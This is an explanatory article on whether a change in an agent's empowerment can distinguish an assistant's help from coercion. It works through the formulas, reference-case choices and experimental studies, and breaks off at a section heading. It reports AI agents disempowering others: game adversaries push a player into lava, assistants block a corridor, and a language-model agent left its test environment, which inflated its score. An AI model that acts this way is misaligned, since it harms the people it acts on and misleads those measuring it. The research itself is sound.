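# Change in the influenced agent's empowerment as a test of helping versus coercing

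## What is empowerment, and why might a change in it tell help from coercion?

In research on artificial agents, empowerment measures, in bits, how far an agent's actions can determine what happens next. Researchers first proposed it as a goal for a single robot or simulated animal that had no particular task. Later work applied it to pairs of agents, which suggests a way to test one agent's influence on another by checking whether the influenced agent's empowerment went up or down.

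Suppose a person is in a hallway with three doors, only one of which is unlocked. An assistant (the influencer) controls the locks but doesn't know where the person (the influenced agent) wants to go. If the assistant unlocks the other two doors, the person can reach more places. If it locks the one that was open, the person can go nowhere. The empowerment-change test counts unlocking as help because it raises the person's empowerment, and locking as coercion because it reduces that empowerment. Much of the test's appeal is that neither verdict requires knowing the person's destination.

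### From options to bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv argue in *Empowerment* (2005) that sugar, status and money all provide more options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time and more places to reproduce, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Counting the available actions is a poor way to measure these options, because several actions can have the same result, as with three keys to the same door, and one action can have different results on different occasions. The paper instead uses information theory, the mathematics of communication. It treats the agent's choice of action as a message, some trace of which arrives in a later state of the world.

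Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, that one variable reveals about another. For a sent signal X and a received signal Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ ( p(y|x) / p(y) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of x and y, p(x) is how often the sender picks x, p(y|x) is the chance of receiving y after x, and p(y) is the overall chance of receiving y. If Y comes out the same way whatever X was, the ratio is always one, its logarithm is zero, and so is the total. In the hallway, X is the person's move and Y is the place where they end up. Mutual information depends on habit. Someone who walks to the kitchen every time has a mutual information of zero even in a building with every door open, because there was never any uncertainty about the move for the outcome to resolve.

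Channel capacity takes habit out. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing X could produce, so it depends only on p(y|x), that is, on how the world responds. Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as the capacity of the channel from actions to later perceptions:

𝔈ₜ = max over p(aₜⁿ) of I(Aₜⁿ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Aₜⁿ is a sequence of n actions beginning at time t, and Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent's sensors register n steps later, where n is called the horizon. The definition uses sensor readings rather than the state of the whole world because an effect adds to an agent's empowerment only if the agent perceives it, directly or indirectly. For example, a neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the result. If a person can tell all the relevant places apart, the choice between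 sensor readings and states makes no difference, and it is simpler to speak of later states.

When each action has only one possible outcome, a person who can bring about k distinct outcomes has log₂ k bits of empowerment. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, which here is zero. Uncertainty about the outcome is greatest when all k outcomes are equally likely, where it equals log₂ k bits. The person can reach that maximum by choosing one action for each outcome and picking among those actions with equal probability.

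With one door unlocked, the person in the hallway can stay put or enter one room, so k is 2 and empowerment is 1 bit. Unlocking the other two doors makes k equal to 4 and empowerment 2 bits, a gain of one bit. Locking everything makes k equal to 1 and empowerment zero, a loss of one bit. Spare keys change none of these figures. (Other versions of the measure count differently. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use one that counts whole trajectories, so that two distinguishable routes to the same kitchen are two options.)

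Because the measure is logarithmic, each extra bit means twice as many reachable places. The two rooms that add a full bit for the person in the hallway therefore add only about 0.04 bits for someone who can already reach 64 places. Gaining or losing a few options changes the measure much more for people with few options than for people with many.

Unreliability also reduces empowerment. If a faulty keypad sends the person to the wrong one of two rooms one time in ten, capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. If it is wrong half the time, capacity is zero, although the person may still end up in either room. Empowerment therefore differs from a simple count of reachable states, because a state adds to it only to the extent that the person's choice affects whether they reach it. Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013), describe it as combining controllability,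 the agent's influence on the world, and observability, the agent's perception of that influence.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do and does not predict what it will do. The action probabilities that achieve the maximum are used to score a situation, and an agent that seeks empowerment does not act on them. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent that prefers a place from which it could jump off a cliff but will not jump, because it would have fewer options at the bottom. Likewise, a high score for the hallway means that the person could go to many rooms, though they may only ever want to go to one.

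### Why the sign matters

There are other ways to put a number on influence. A natural one is to compare what the influenced agent does with and without the influencer. If p₀(a) is the probability of action a without the influence and p₁(a) the probability with it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, is

D = Σ p₁(a) log₂ ( p₁(a) / p₀(a) )

It is zero when behaviour is unchanged and positive otherwise. It is never negative, and that is its weakness for the present purpose.

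Suppose a person leaves a building by the east door and the west door equally often. After the influencer acts, the person takes the east door three times out of four, a divergence of about 0.19 bits. The influencer might have jammed the west door on half of all days, forcing the person to go east on those days. Or the influencer might have opened a café just beyond the east door, and the person likes coffee. The change in behaviour, and therefore the divergence, is the same in both cases.

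Unlike a gap between two patterns of behaviour, which has only a size, a change in empowerment also has a direction. On a day when the west door is jammed, only one of the two destinations is possible, so empowerment drops from 1 bit to zero. The café adds a third destination, so empowerment rises from 1 bit to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits.

The change in how well the person's life goes, or in how often they reach their goal, can also be positive or negative, and is arguably closer to what people mean by help. But the influencer has to know the goal to compute it. An assistant that doesn't know the goal can still compute the change in empowerment, though whether the sign of that change correctly distinguishes help from coercion is a separate question.

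### From lone agents to companions and adversaries

Klyubin and colleagues tested their 2005 definition of empowerment on a simulated agent alone in an otherwise empty grid with a single signal source, where they searched for the sensors and actuators that would give the agent the most control. The definition had nothing to do with helping. According to Salge and Polani, Salge and colleagues first suggested in 2014 that a robot could choose its own actions to raise a human's empowerment, which is the core of the two-agent scheme.

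The first detailed demonstration came from computer games. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) describes a companion character meant to support a player in any game, without a programmer defining support for each one. The companion picks the action that maximises a weighted sum of three expected quantities: the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), the companion's own empowerment (0.2) and "transfer empowerment" (0.3). Transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to what the player later perceives, and including it keeps the companion where it can affect the player. The paper suggests that raising the empowerment of an agent with goals can count as supporting it, and derives from this the hypothesis that such a character will behave like a companion.

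In a small dungeon game, the companion killed an enemy that was about to shoot the player whenever the weight on the player's empowerment was above zero, regardless of the other two weights. It also followed the player through a narrow corridor that it would have avoided if guided only by its own empowerment, and it kept out of squares where it would block the player's path. The paper also mentions, but does not test, a companion that stays at a distance to unlock doors.

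In the demonstration, the companion at first protected the player only if it looked more steps ahead than the player had health points. In many games a wounded character moves as freely as a healthy one until its health reaches zero, so an injury removed no options within a shorter horizon and did not lower the player's empowerment. The authors fixed this by making wounded characters' actions less reliable. That is sensible in a game, but it changed how the game world works rather than the measure. The evidence as a whole is also qualitative. The authors built the scenes themselves and described what the companion did in them, and no human players took part.

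*Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, a companion paper from the same year by Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, comes nearer to a theory of good and bad influence. It concerns machines that make art with people. They treat support as helping another agent to overcome constraints and antagonism as imposing them, and they propose that an agent can support another by maximising the other's empowerment and antagonise it by minimising that empowerment. In their account, antagonism can be beneficial. A drawing program might restrict its human partner to thick brushes, or show the canvas only in grey, so that the partner learns to work within the limit. They call this positive antagonism, and call antagonism negative when the constraints are permanent. So the work that came closest to the test already allowed for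 losses of empowerment that do someone good. The paper reports no experiment, only predictions about how three existing systems would behave.

They also note that their constraints concern only which actions are possible, and they leave for later the "soft constraints" that come from what is desirable. A threat works through soft constraints, since it can leave a door unlocked but make walking through it a bad idea.

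Salge and Polani applied the scheme to robots in 2017. The three laws in their title are Isaac Asimov's fictional rules that a robot must not harm humans, must obey them and must protect itself. Because robots have trouble with words like "harm", the paper proposes a quantity to replace each law. The human's empowerment stands in for safety, the robot's own empowerment for self-preservation, and the capacity from the human's actions to the robot's sensors for obedience. In one simulation, a laser beam bars a person's way but cannot damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam, so a robot that maximises that empowerment will do so. The robot doesn't need to know whether the person wants to cross, but it does need a model of what the person can do and perceive, and of what follows from their actions. Salge and Polani admit that such a model is not trivial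 to obtain.

They write that the heuristics are not a complete account of ethical behaviour for robots. They call the horizon a critical limitation and illustrate it with environmental law, which restricts freedom to act in the short run to prevent damage in the long run. A robot with a short horizon would register only the restriction.

A year later, *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) kept the dungeon game but created an adversary by giving the player's empowerment a negative weight, −0.5. When the adversary could only move, it walked up to the player and got in the way. Once it could also push, it shoved the player into lava and blocked every route back. Transfer empowerment kept a positive weight, 0.1 for the adversary and 0.3 for the companion, so both characters try to stay in a position to affect the player. The sign on the player's empowerment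 separates friend from enemy in these programs, which directly illustrates the idea behind the test.

One result of that study complicates this, though. The experimenters gave the adversary the power to heal the player. It still pushed the player into the lava, but when the player was close to death, it healed them just enough to survive and too little to get back to safety. Keeping the player alive added to the adversary's own empowerment because it could control a living player. A dead player has no empowerment, so each act of healing raises the player's empowerment compared with doing nothing. But the adversary's conduct as a whole drastically lowers it compared with leaving the player alone on the platform from the start. Whether the adversary's behavior counts as help or coercion under this test therefore depends on the reference case, meaning the situation against which one measures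 the change.

### An objective is not yet a definition

The companion paper and the robotics paper propose that an assistant maximise human or player empowerment, and the later *Assistance via Empowerment* develops the same objective. None of the works described here defines help as a rise in empowerment or coercion as a fall. The paper on creative machines comes closest, but its terms are support and antagonism, with the exception for beneficial constraints. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, writing nearly a decade after the robotics proposal, explicitly decline to claim that empowerment is a safe objective by itself. The empowerment-change test goes further than all of these works because it uses a quantity meant to guide an assistant to judge what the assistant did.

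Using a change in empowerment to define help and coercion requires more than using empowerment as an assistant's objective. An assistant choosing between actions only needs to rank them, and subtracting a fixed baseline from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The test needs a baseline because a rise or fall has to be measured against something. An objective can also be useful if it works well most of the time, whereas one clear case of coercion with no loss of empowerment is enough to refute a definition.

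Judging the test requires definitions of help, coercion, manipulation and deception that don't depend on it. Philosophers dispute the exact boundaries of all four, so these are working definitions. Help is influence that leaves the influenced agent better off or better able to achieve what they care about. Coercion is getting someone to act by force or by threatening to make the alternatives worse. Manipulation is steering someone's choice by weakening or bypassing their reasoning, for instance by using their guilt to get them to take the east door. Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief, on most accounts intentionally, as when the assistant says that an unlocked door is locked.

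The hallway example does not clearly fit these definitions. Locking every door leaves the person stuck, but it is unclear whether this is coercion if the assistant is not trying to get them to do anything. The test also has only two labels, so manipulative or deceptive influence must be labeled as help or coercion, or left unlabeled if empowerment does not change.

The test also runs together four claims that can be true or false separately:

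1. A rise in empowerment implies help. This is false if someone can gain options and be no better off, or be wronged in the process.
2. Help implies a rise in empowerment. This is false if a person can benefit from influence that leaves their options as they were, or takes some away.
3. A fall in empowerment implies coercion. This is false if options can disappear by accident, or for the person's own good, or without anyone trying to make them act.
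4. Coercion implies a fall in empowerment. This is false if a threat can succeed while every option stays available.

Different uses of the test depend on different claims. A developer who trains an assistant to raise people's empowerment relies on the claim that a rise means help, and can accept missing some kinds of help that involve no rise. Someone who wants to detect coercion needs both that a fall in empowerment means coercion and that coercion produces a fall. If the first claim is false, the test will wrongly flag a parent who locks the medicine cabinet. If the second is false, it will miss a robbery in which the victim was technically free to refuse.

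## How is the change calculated, and compared with what?

The calculation is a subtraction. Take the influenced agent's empowerment, or some related quantity M, given what the influencer actually does, and subtract the same quantity in a reference case:

Δ = M(actual conduct) − M(reference case)

Under the empowerment-change test, a positive Δ means help and a negative Δ means coercion. To calculate this difference, someone has to choose whose actions and which states count, how many steps ahead to look, which measure to use for M, and what the reference case is. Each choice can change Δ from positive to negative even if the influencer's conduct stays the same.

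### Whose actions, and which states?

One act can influence several people. If an assistant drags a cabinet out of one person's doorway and leaves it in another's, the first person gains access to a room and the second loses it. Each person has their own Δ, and the formula contains no rule for adding them up. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation by training an assistant to serve a "user" and then calculating its effect on the empowerment of a "bystander".

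The choice of which states to count matters just as much. Suppose a person can enter either of two rooms and can also leave the hall light on or off. If only the person's position counts, there are two outcomes and empowerment is 1 bit. If the light counts too, there are four outcomes and empowerment is 2 bits. Now an assistant opens a third room but removes the light switch. There are then three outcomes whether or not the light counts, so empowerment is 1.58 bits. The change is +0.58 bits if only position counts and −0.42 bits if the light counts too.

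Whether to count staying put as an outcome is also a choice of this kind. It counted in the hallway with three doors. In the examples below it doesn't, because the person has to go through a door, so two open doors give exactly 1 bit and four give 2.

### How far ahead?

Suppose a person stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a room they can't leave. Their empowerment is 2 bits at a horizon of one step, and still 2 bits at two steps, because they can't go any further. An influencer moves them instead to a passage whose only exit leads to eight doors. They can reach only one place in one step, so their empowerment is zero at that horizon, but they can reach eight places in two steps, which gives 3 bits. The move therefore lowers their empowerment by 2 bits at one step and raises it by 1 bit at two.

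This also happens with trained assistants. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained an assistant to maximise the "choice" of another agent, the leader, measured mainly by the number or variety of states the leader could reach. They tried look-ahead horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and varied how heavily the assistant discounted the leader's later choice. In one small grid, the leader could reach an apple only while the assistant stood on a switch that held a door open. The assistant went to the switch with longer horizons and less discounting, but with short horizons and heavy discounting it did nothing useful and the leader never got the apple.

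In another grid, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end. With little discounting, the assistant kept out of the leader's way when the horizon was long, but stood at the mouth of the corridor and shut the leader out when the horizon was short. Few states can be reached from a dead end within a short horizon, so blocking the leader's path to the apple kept the leader's measured choice high.

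A longer horizon doesn't seem to make every method safer. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran the algorithm from *Assistance via Empowerment* on the same grids. The assistant opened the door at a horizon of 3 but not at 1 or 12, and it blocked the corridor at 3 and 12 but not at 1. They suspect the cause is the algorithm's approximation, which mixes in some of the assistant's own empowerment.

### Capacity or actual behaviour?

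Channel capacity, the standard measure, ignores the person's habits. Effective empowerment takes them into account: it is the mutual information under the policy the person really follows, a policy being a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The name comes from Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, who define it for a single current action aₜ:

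I( aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ )

Here sₜ is the present state and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. Each further step is γ times as likely as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1, so there is no sharp horizon, although a small γ makes the horizon effectively short. They then add up these terms over time, giving later ones less weight. One reason they give for dropping the maximisation is that an assistant can collect samples of what a person does, but not of what the person would do under a more powerful policy.

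The two measures can change in opposite directions. Suppose four rooms are open to someone who goes to the kitchen 91% of the time and to each of the other three rooms 3% of the time. Capacity is 2 bits and effective empowerment is 0.58 bits. The assistant then locks the kitchen and one other room, and the person chooses evenly between the two that are left. Capacity falls to 1 bit, but effective empowerment rises by 0.42 bits, to 1 bit, even though the person has lost the room they almost always chose.

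Effective empowerment also depends on how competent the agent is. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, apply it to language models that take actions in text games and on websites. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, average effective empowerment in a grid game fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, although the rules of the game had not changed. A fall in effective empowerment may therefore mean that the agent has fewer options, or that it has become worse at using the options it has.

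### Counting states instead

Franzmeyer and colleagues propose three simpler measures, which they order from the most literal to the cheapest. Discrete choice is the number of distinct states the leader reaches with some positive probability after n steps. They assume a leader who favours better actions but gives every action some chance, so this comes to the same thing as counting reachable options. Entropic choice also takes the probabilities into account:

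EC = − Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the chance that the leader is in state s after n steps. It is never larger than the logarithm of discrete choice, and it equals that logarithm when all the reachable states are equally likely. Immediate choice applies the same formula to the leader's next action instead of its later state. This is a fair substitute if the horizon is one step and different actions always lead to different places.

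Entropic choice is what mutual information would be without the subtraction for noise, so

effective empowerment = EC − (uncertainty about the outcome, given the action)

The two measures agree in a world without chance because there is no noise to subtract. Where there is chance, entropic choice includes the noise. If a person always enters the kitchen, and an assistant then makes the keypad send them to the wrong room 11% of the time, the person's entropic choice rises from zero to 0.5 bits.

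An assistant that shares the environment could also raise the entropy of the joint state by moving about unpredictably. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore calculate the entropy given the assistant's actions, which removes the variety those actions produce but not noise from other sources.

Yang and colleagues object to reachability measures for a related reason. A state can remain reachable even when the influenced agent can no longer affect whether it occurs, as with a keypad that is wrong half the time.

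### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from a different complaint. In their view power is the ability to attain goals, and channel capacity has no clear interpretation in those terms. Their measure has two stages. The first, C, is how well a person in state s would attain one possible goal g, where a goal is simply a set of states in which the person would have what they want:

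C(s, g) = 1, if s is in g

C(s, g) = 0, if s is a final state outside g

C(s, g) = γ · 𝔼[ C(s′, g) ], otherwise

In the last line, s′ is the next state and 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen next, assuming that the person behaves as someone with goal g would, that other people behave as they do on average over the goals they might have, and that the AI system follows its own policy. The factor γ, again between 0 and 1, discounts for delay, so C is a discounted probability of success. With γ at 0.9, a room that the person is certain to reach in one step has a C of 0.9, and one that takes two steps has a C of 0.81.

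The second stage combines all the possible goals into the person's individual power, in bits:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over every goal in a chosen set, and the logarithm puts the result on the same scale as empowerment. (This I is not the mutual information, which is written with two arguments.) If a person can choose among k goals and reach any of them with certainty and without delay, I is log₂ k.

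The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals a person can reliably attain. Suppose one person can attain either of two goals for certain, and another has a 50% chance at whichever of four goals they pick. If ζ were 1, both sums would be 2 and the two people would be equally powerful. With ζ at 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, the first sum is 2 and the second is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the first person has 1 bit of power and the second has none. They favour 2 partly because it gives a person who faces k equally likely outcomes, whatever they do, −log₂ k bits, the negative of what a person in full control of those outcomes would have.

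Most of this form follows from axioms. They require that improving any one attainable goal always increases power, that unreachable goals make no difference, and that power adds up across two unconnected situations. Together with a few similar conditions, these imply that the formula must be the logarithm of a sum of powers. The axioms for C determine it less fully, so the paper uses the simplest function that satisfies them and acknowledges that this is a pragmatic choice.

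Heitzig and Potham also prove that I is at least as large as channel capacity for a single choice in which every outcome is a goal, the person never makes a mistake, and ζ is 1. This can fail when the person makes mistakes, because mistakes reduce I but not capacity. Suppose both doors work perfectly, but the signs are so poor that the person takes the wrong door 11% of the time. Capacity is 1 bit, while I, with ζ at 2 and ignoring delay, is 0.66 bits. An assistant that repaints the signs clearly enough to prevent these mistakes raises I by 0.34 bits and leaves capacity unchanged.

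Moving the fault from the signs to the keypad shows how all these measures handle noise. The table assumes that the person is equally likely to pick each room, that the rooms are the only goals, that delay doesn't matter and that ζ is 2. The table lists discrete choice as a logarithm so that every entry is in bits.

| Keypad | Discrete and entropic choice | Capacity | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
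| Two rooms, never misfires | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two rooms, misfires 11% of the time | 1 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Two rooms, picks one at random | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Three rooms, right 60% of the time, each wrong room 20% | 1.58 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Effective empowerment equals capacity in this example, because choosing evenly already sends the most information when the fault is symmetrical. If an influencer makes the good keypad misfire 11% of the time, capacity halves but the choice measures don't change. If the influencer replaces the good keypad with the three-room one, choice rises by 0.58 bits, capacity falls by 0.79 and goal-attainment power falls by 0.89. So whether the change is positive or negative can depend on the measure, even when everyone agrees on the facts, the horizon and the reference case.

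### What each measure requires

Calculating capacity requires a model of the person's actions and their effects, which Salge and Polani admit is not trivial to obtain. Given such a model of a small world, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard iterative procedure, finds the capacity. Longer action sequences make the calculation difficult because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly. With five possible moves, there are 125 sequences of three steps and about 244 million of twelve.

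Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that their choice measures can in principle be estimated from observed changes of state alone, without a simulator or a list of the leader's actions. In their larger games, however, looking many steps ahead took too much computation, so they used immediate choice instead. They calculated it directly from the leader's policy to keep estimation errors out of the results. The experiments in those games therefore don't test how well an assistant would do if it had to estimate the leader's choice by watching.

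For effective empowerment the usual method is contrastive learning. Song and colleagues use it for agents that read and write text, in four steps:

1. Record what the agent observed, what it did and what it observed some steps later.
2. Convert each piece of text into a list of numbers with a pretrained language encoder, so that two descriptions of the same situation come out close together.
3. Train one score for how well a later observation fits the earlier observation and action together, and another for how well it fits the earlier observation alone. The training task is to pick out the true later observation from among decoys taken from other runs.
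4. Subtract the second score from the first and average over the records.

The difference between the scores approximates, on a logarithmic scale, how much the action changed the odds of what came later. The average of this difference is effective empowerment.

Song and colleagues checked the estimator on a text version of a grid world and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could also calculate the values directly. The estimated and calculated values had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94. When they paraphrased the descriptions of the puzzle, the estimator's typical error was 0.13 bits, compared with 0.44 bits for a method that counts every distinct sentence as a distinct state. An error of 0.13 bits is still large, since agents in the puzzle average only about 0.3 bits.

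In one experiment, the estimate for typing invalid login details averaged −0.094 bits, although the exact quantity cannot be negative. Song and colleagues attribute this to the approximation. With a limited number of decoys or imperfect training, each of the two scores can be wrong, and the errors need not cancel. An error of this size matters more for the empowerment-change test than for ranking agents, because the test depends on whether the change is positive or negative.

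Myers and colleagues note a similar offset in their own estimator and correctly say that it doesn't affect an assistant that only maximises the score. It can, however, affect a measured change in the score. Two estimators, one trained with the influencer present and the other on the reference case, may have different offsets, and the difference between them becomes part of Δ.

Varied but useless results can also inflate empowerment scores. Song and colleagues found that one model scored surprisingly high on a set of Reddit tasks, where 40% of its runs had left the test environment for real websites. In a customer-service test, the smaller models invented many different invalid commands, received many different error messages, and scored higher than the largest model. An influencer could presumably raise someone's score in the same way by surrounding them with responsive but pointless gadgets.

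These experiments estimate each language model's own empowerment. Applying the method to influence would require recording the influenced agent's observations and actions both with the influencer and in the reference case. Myers and colleagues list the need to observe the human's actions among the main limitations of their approach.

Goal-attainment power needs the most inputs: a model of how the world works, a set of possible goals, and a model of how people behave given each goal. Heitzig and Potham sketch a behaviour model that mixes habit with noisy deliberate choice and includes people's possibly mistaken beliefs about what others will do. Their method does not require knowing which goal a person has. They admit that the list of goals can distort the result, for example if it divides some goals more finely than others. If "being in the kitchen" is one entry and the library is split into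 three entries for three reading corners, then closing the kitchen and opening the library is a gain of 1.58 bits, whereas with one entry per room it is no change. Their theory covers finite worlds that never return to an earlier state, where one can calculate everything by working backwards from the final states. They leave estimation in large worlds to a later paper.

### Compared with what?

Suppose one of four doors is open and the assistant opens a second. The person can now choose between two rooms, which is 1 bit of empowerment. If the assistant had done nothing, the person would have had one room and 0 bits, so the change is +1 bit compared with doing nothing. If the assistant had opened all four doors, the person would have had 2 bits, so the change is −1 bit compared with opening them all. Whether the assistant should have opened all four is a moral question that we can't settle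 by calculation.

The change in empowerment needs to be measured against what would have happened without the assistant, because a before-and-after comparison can count help as a loss. Suppose all four doors are open, a timer is about to lock three of them, and the assistant wedges one of those three open. The person goes from 2 bits to 1, but would have had zero without the assistant. Most people would say that the assistant helped.

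This still leaves "otherwise" undefined. It could mean that the assistant is absent, inactive or acting at random. An inactive assistant could still block a doorway, unlike an absent one. In the example with one open door, an assistant that chose one of the four doors at random and made sure it was unlocked would leave the person with 0.75 bits on average. Compared with that, deliberately opening a second door adds only 0.25 bits.

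### The subtraction over a whole episode

Yang and colleagues give the most explicit formal version, for the case where the influencer is an assistant with policy π and the influenced agent is a bystander. It begins with effective empowerment over a horizon of H steps:

Eᴴ(s; π) = I( A₀, …, A_H₋₁ ; S_H | S₀ = s )

The A's are the bystander's actions over the next H steps and S_H is the state at the end of them. The mutual information is taken with everyone following their own policy, so the assistant's policy affects the result. But an assistant also affects which states the bystander gets into, so the next step is a discounted sum over the whole episode:

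J(π) = 𝔼[ Σₜ γᵗ Eᴴ(Sₜ; π) ]

Disempowerment is then the reference policy's sum minus the actual policy's:

D(π, π_ref) = J(π_ref) − J(π)

D is Δ with the sign reversed, so the assistant disempowers the bystander if D is greater than zero. The paper offers D as a measure of lost agency and doesn't call it coercion.

The sum requires a further choice, the discount γ, which can also decide whether a move counts as empowering. In the earlier example, with a horizon of one step and a person who picks evenly, the hall with four dead-end rooms contributes 2 bits at once and nothing afterwards. The passage that leads to eight doors contributes nothing at first and 3 bits one step later, which are worth 3γ after discounting. Moving the person from the hall to the passage therefore disempowers them if γ is below two thirds and empowers them if it is above. With a horizon of two steps, the eight doors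 count twice, once from the passage and once from in front of them, so the passage has the higher total at any γ.

Adding up empowerment over time can also hide early losses behind later gains. Suppose that in the reference case a person has 2 bits of empowerment at each of 50 steps. The influencer instead locks them up for the first ten steps, leaving them with zero bits, and then gives them 3 bits at each of the remaining forty. Without discounting, the total rises from 100 to 120 bits, so the episode counts as help even though it includes a period of complete confinement.

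The program Yang and colleagues use differs from their definition in several ways. From a given state, it tries each of the bystander's possible first actions. After that first action the bystander moves at random, and everyone else, including the assistant, moves at random throughout. The program repeats this simulation many times with a horizon of three steps, records only the square where the bystander ends up, and calculates how much knowing the first action helps predict that square.

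Random moves are useful here because the bystanders in these experiments are planners that take a shortest path to their goal. Like someone who walks to the kitchen every time, such a planner has little or no effective empowerment, however open the layout. Random moves avoid this problem, but the resulting quantity is no longer the effective empowerment in the definition. The program also misses later choices, because it deliberately varies only the first action. In the passage with one exit, the first move is forced, so the program would return zero bits at a horizon of two steps, where the definition gives 3.

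Assuming that the assistant moves randomly also has a drawback, because its real policy then affects the calculation only through the states it brings about. An assistant that stands next to a doorway and steps into it whenever the bystander comes near would get the same score, in that position, as one that stands there by accident. The blocking would show up in the score only later in the episode, if at all, after the bystander had tried the doorway and ended up somewhere worse.

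### Why a random assistant is not an absent one

For the reference policy π_ref, Yang and colleagues use an assistant that chooses uniformly at random among its possible actions. They label this policy "no assistance" and say they chose it empirically. But a random assistant pushes boxes, sometimes into people's way and sometimes out of it. In one set of experiments, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps, so an assistant choosing uniformly from all its actions would sometimes do that too.

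Whether the baseline is an absent assistant or a random one can reverse the verdict. Suppose a person is in a hall with two open doors, and the assistant has three buttons: do nothing, lock the left door, lock the right door. Without an assistant, the person has 1 bit of empowerment. With an assistant that presses buttons at random, they have 1 bit a third of the time and zero otherwise, an average of 0.33 bits. If the actual assistant locks one of the doors on half of all days, the person has 0.5 bits on average. That is a loss of 0.5 bits compared with no assistant, but a gain of 0.17 bits compared with the random one, so the assistant would count as helpful under the random baseline.

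The error can also go the other way. In one layout that Yang and colleagues describe, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant learns not to move the box. This disempowers the bystander compared with a random assistant, which would sometimes move the box, but changes nothing compared with an absent one. If the assistant should have moved the box, as one may well think, its fault is a failure to help.

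A random reference also depends on how the programmer lists the actions. If the assistant in the hall had two lock buttons for each door instead of one, its abilities would be the same. But the random assistant would leave both doors open only one time in five. The reference value would drop from 0.33 bits to 0.2, making every actual assistant look a little more helpful.

A study can report both comparisons. In a game of tag, Franzmeyer and colleagues compared their trained helpers with helpers that moved at random and, separately, with no helpers. If a study reports only the random comparison, a positive D means that the bystander had less control than it would have had next to an assistant acting at random, but it may still have had more control than it would have had alone.

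## Does raising an agent's empowerment help it?

Researchers have tested the claim that a rise in an agent's empowerment means the agent has been helped. They train an assistant to raise the empowerment of another agent, whose goal the assistant doesn't know, and then measure how well that agent does at a task. If the agent does better, that counts in favour of the claim. But doing better at a task is not quite the same as being helped, and a study can report the improvement without checking that empowerment rose.

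Franzmeyer and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the claim to hold for most goals, citing a theorem by Turner and colleagues (2019). The theorem concerns an agent choosing between two actions that lead to separate sets of future states. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, then under most ways of drawing the agent's goal at random, the action leading to the larger set is more likely to be the best one. For example, a person whose favourite room is unknown is more likely to want the corridor with five rooms than the one with two. This is a good reason for an assistant to open doors when it doesn't know where someone is going. But Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem guarantees nothing about any one agent, so it doesn't show that opening a door helped the person who was actually there.

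### A person trapped by blocks

The historical starting point for these experiments is Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for Assistance via Empowerment. Their method adds the person's empowerment to whatever reward the assistant already has:

R = R_original + c · 𝔈_human

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c is the weight on the person's empowerment. The paper's example is a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or clear a path and let them walk. Clearing the path leaves the person in charge, and it works wherever they are heading.

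In their first experiment, a simulated person on a grid walks greedily towards a goal square but can't move the blocks in the way. The assistant can move a block to any free neighbouring square but can't see the goal. Empowerment was estimated as the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of person and blocks across 1,000 sampled trajectories. The experiment compared this method with goal inference, in which the assistant keeps a list of candidate goals and updates the probability of each as the person moves. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials with random goals and, in brackets, the average number of steps in the successful trials.

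| Assistant | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

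Goal inference failed when the assistant guessed wrong and put a block on top of the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so they stayed stuck until time ran out. The empowerment assistant doesn't guess a goal, so it doesn't get stuck this way. However, from the centre, it needed nearly twice as many steps as goal inference with a short, correct list of possible goals.

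This is strong evidence for a narrow case. A person with a block on every side can hardly do anything, so almost any increase in their options brings them closer to their goal. Du and colleagues reasonably chose these starting positions because assistance matters most there, but as a result the experiment provides little evidence about people who already have plenty of options.

### Sharing control of a lander

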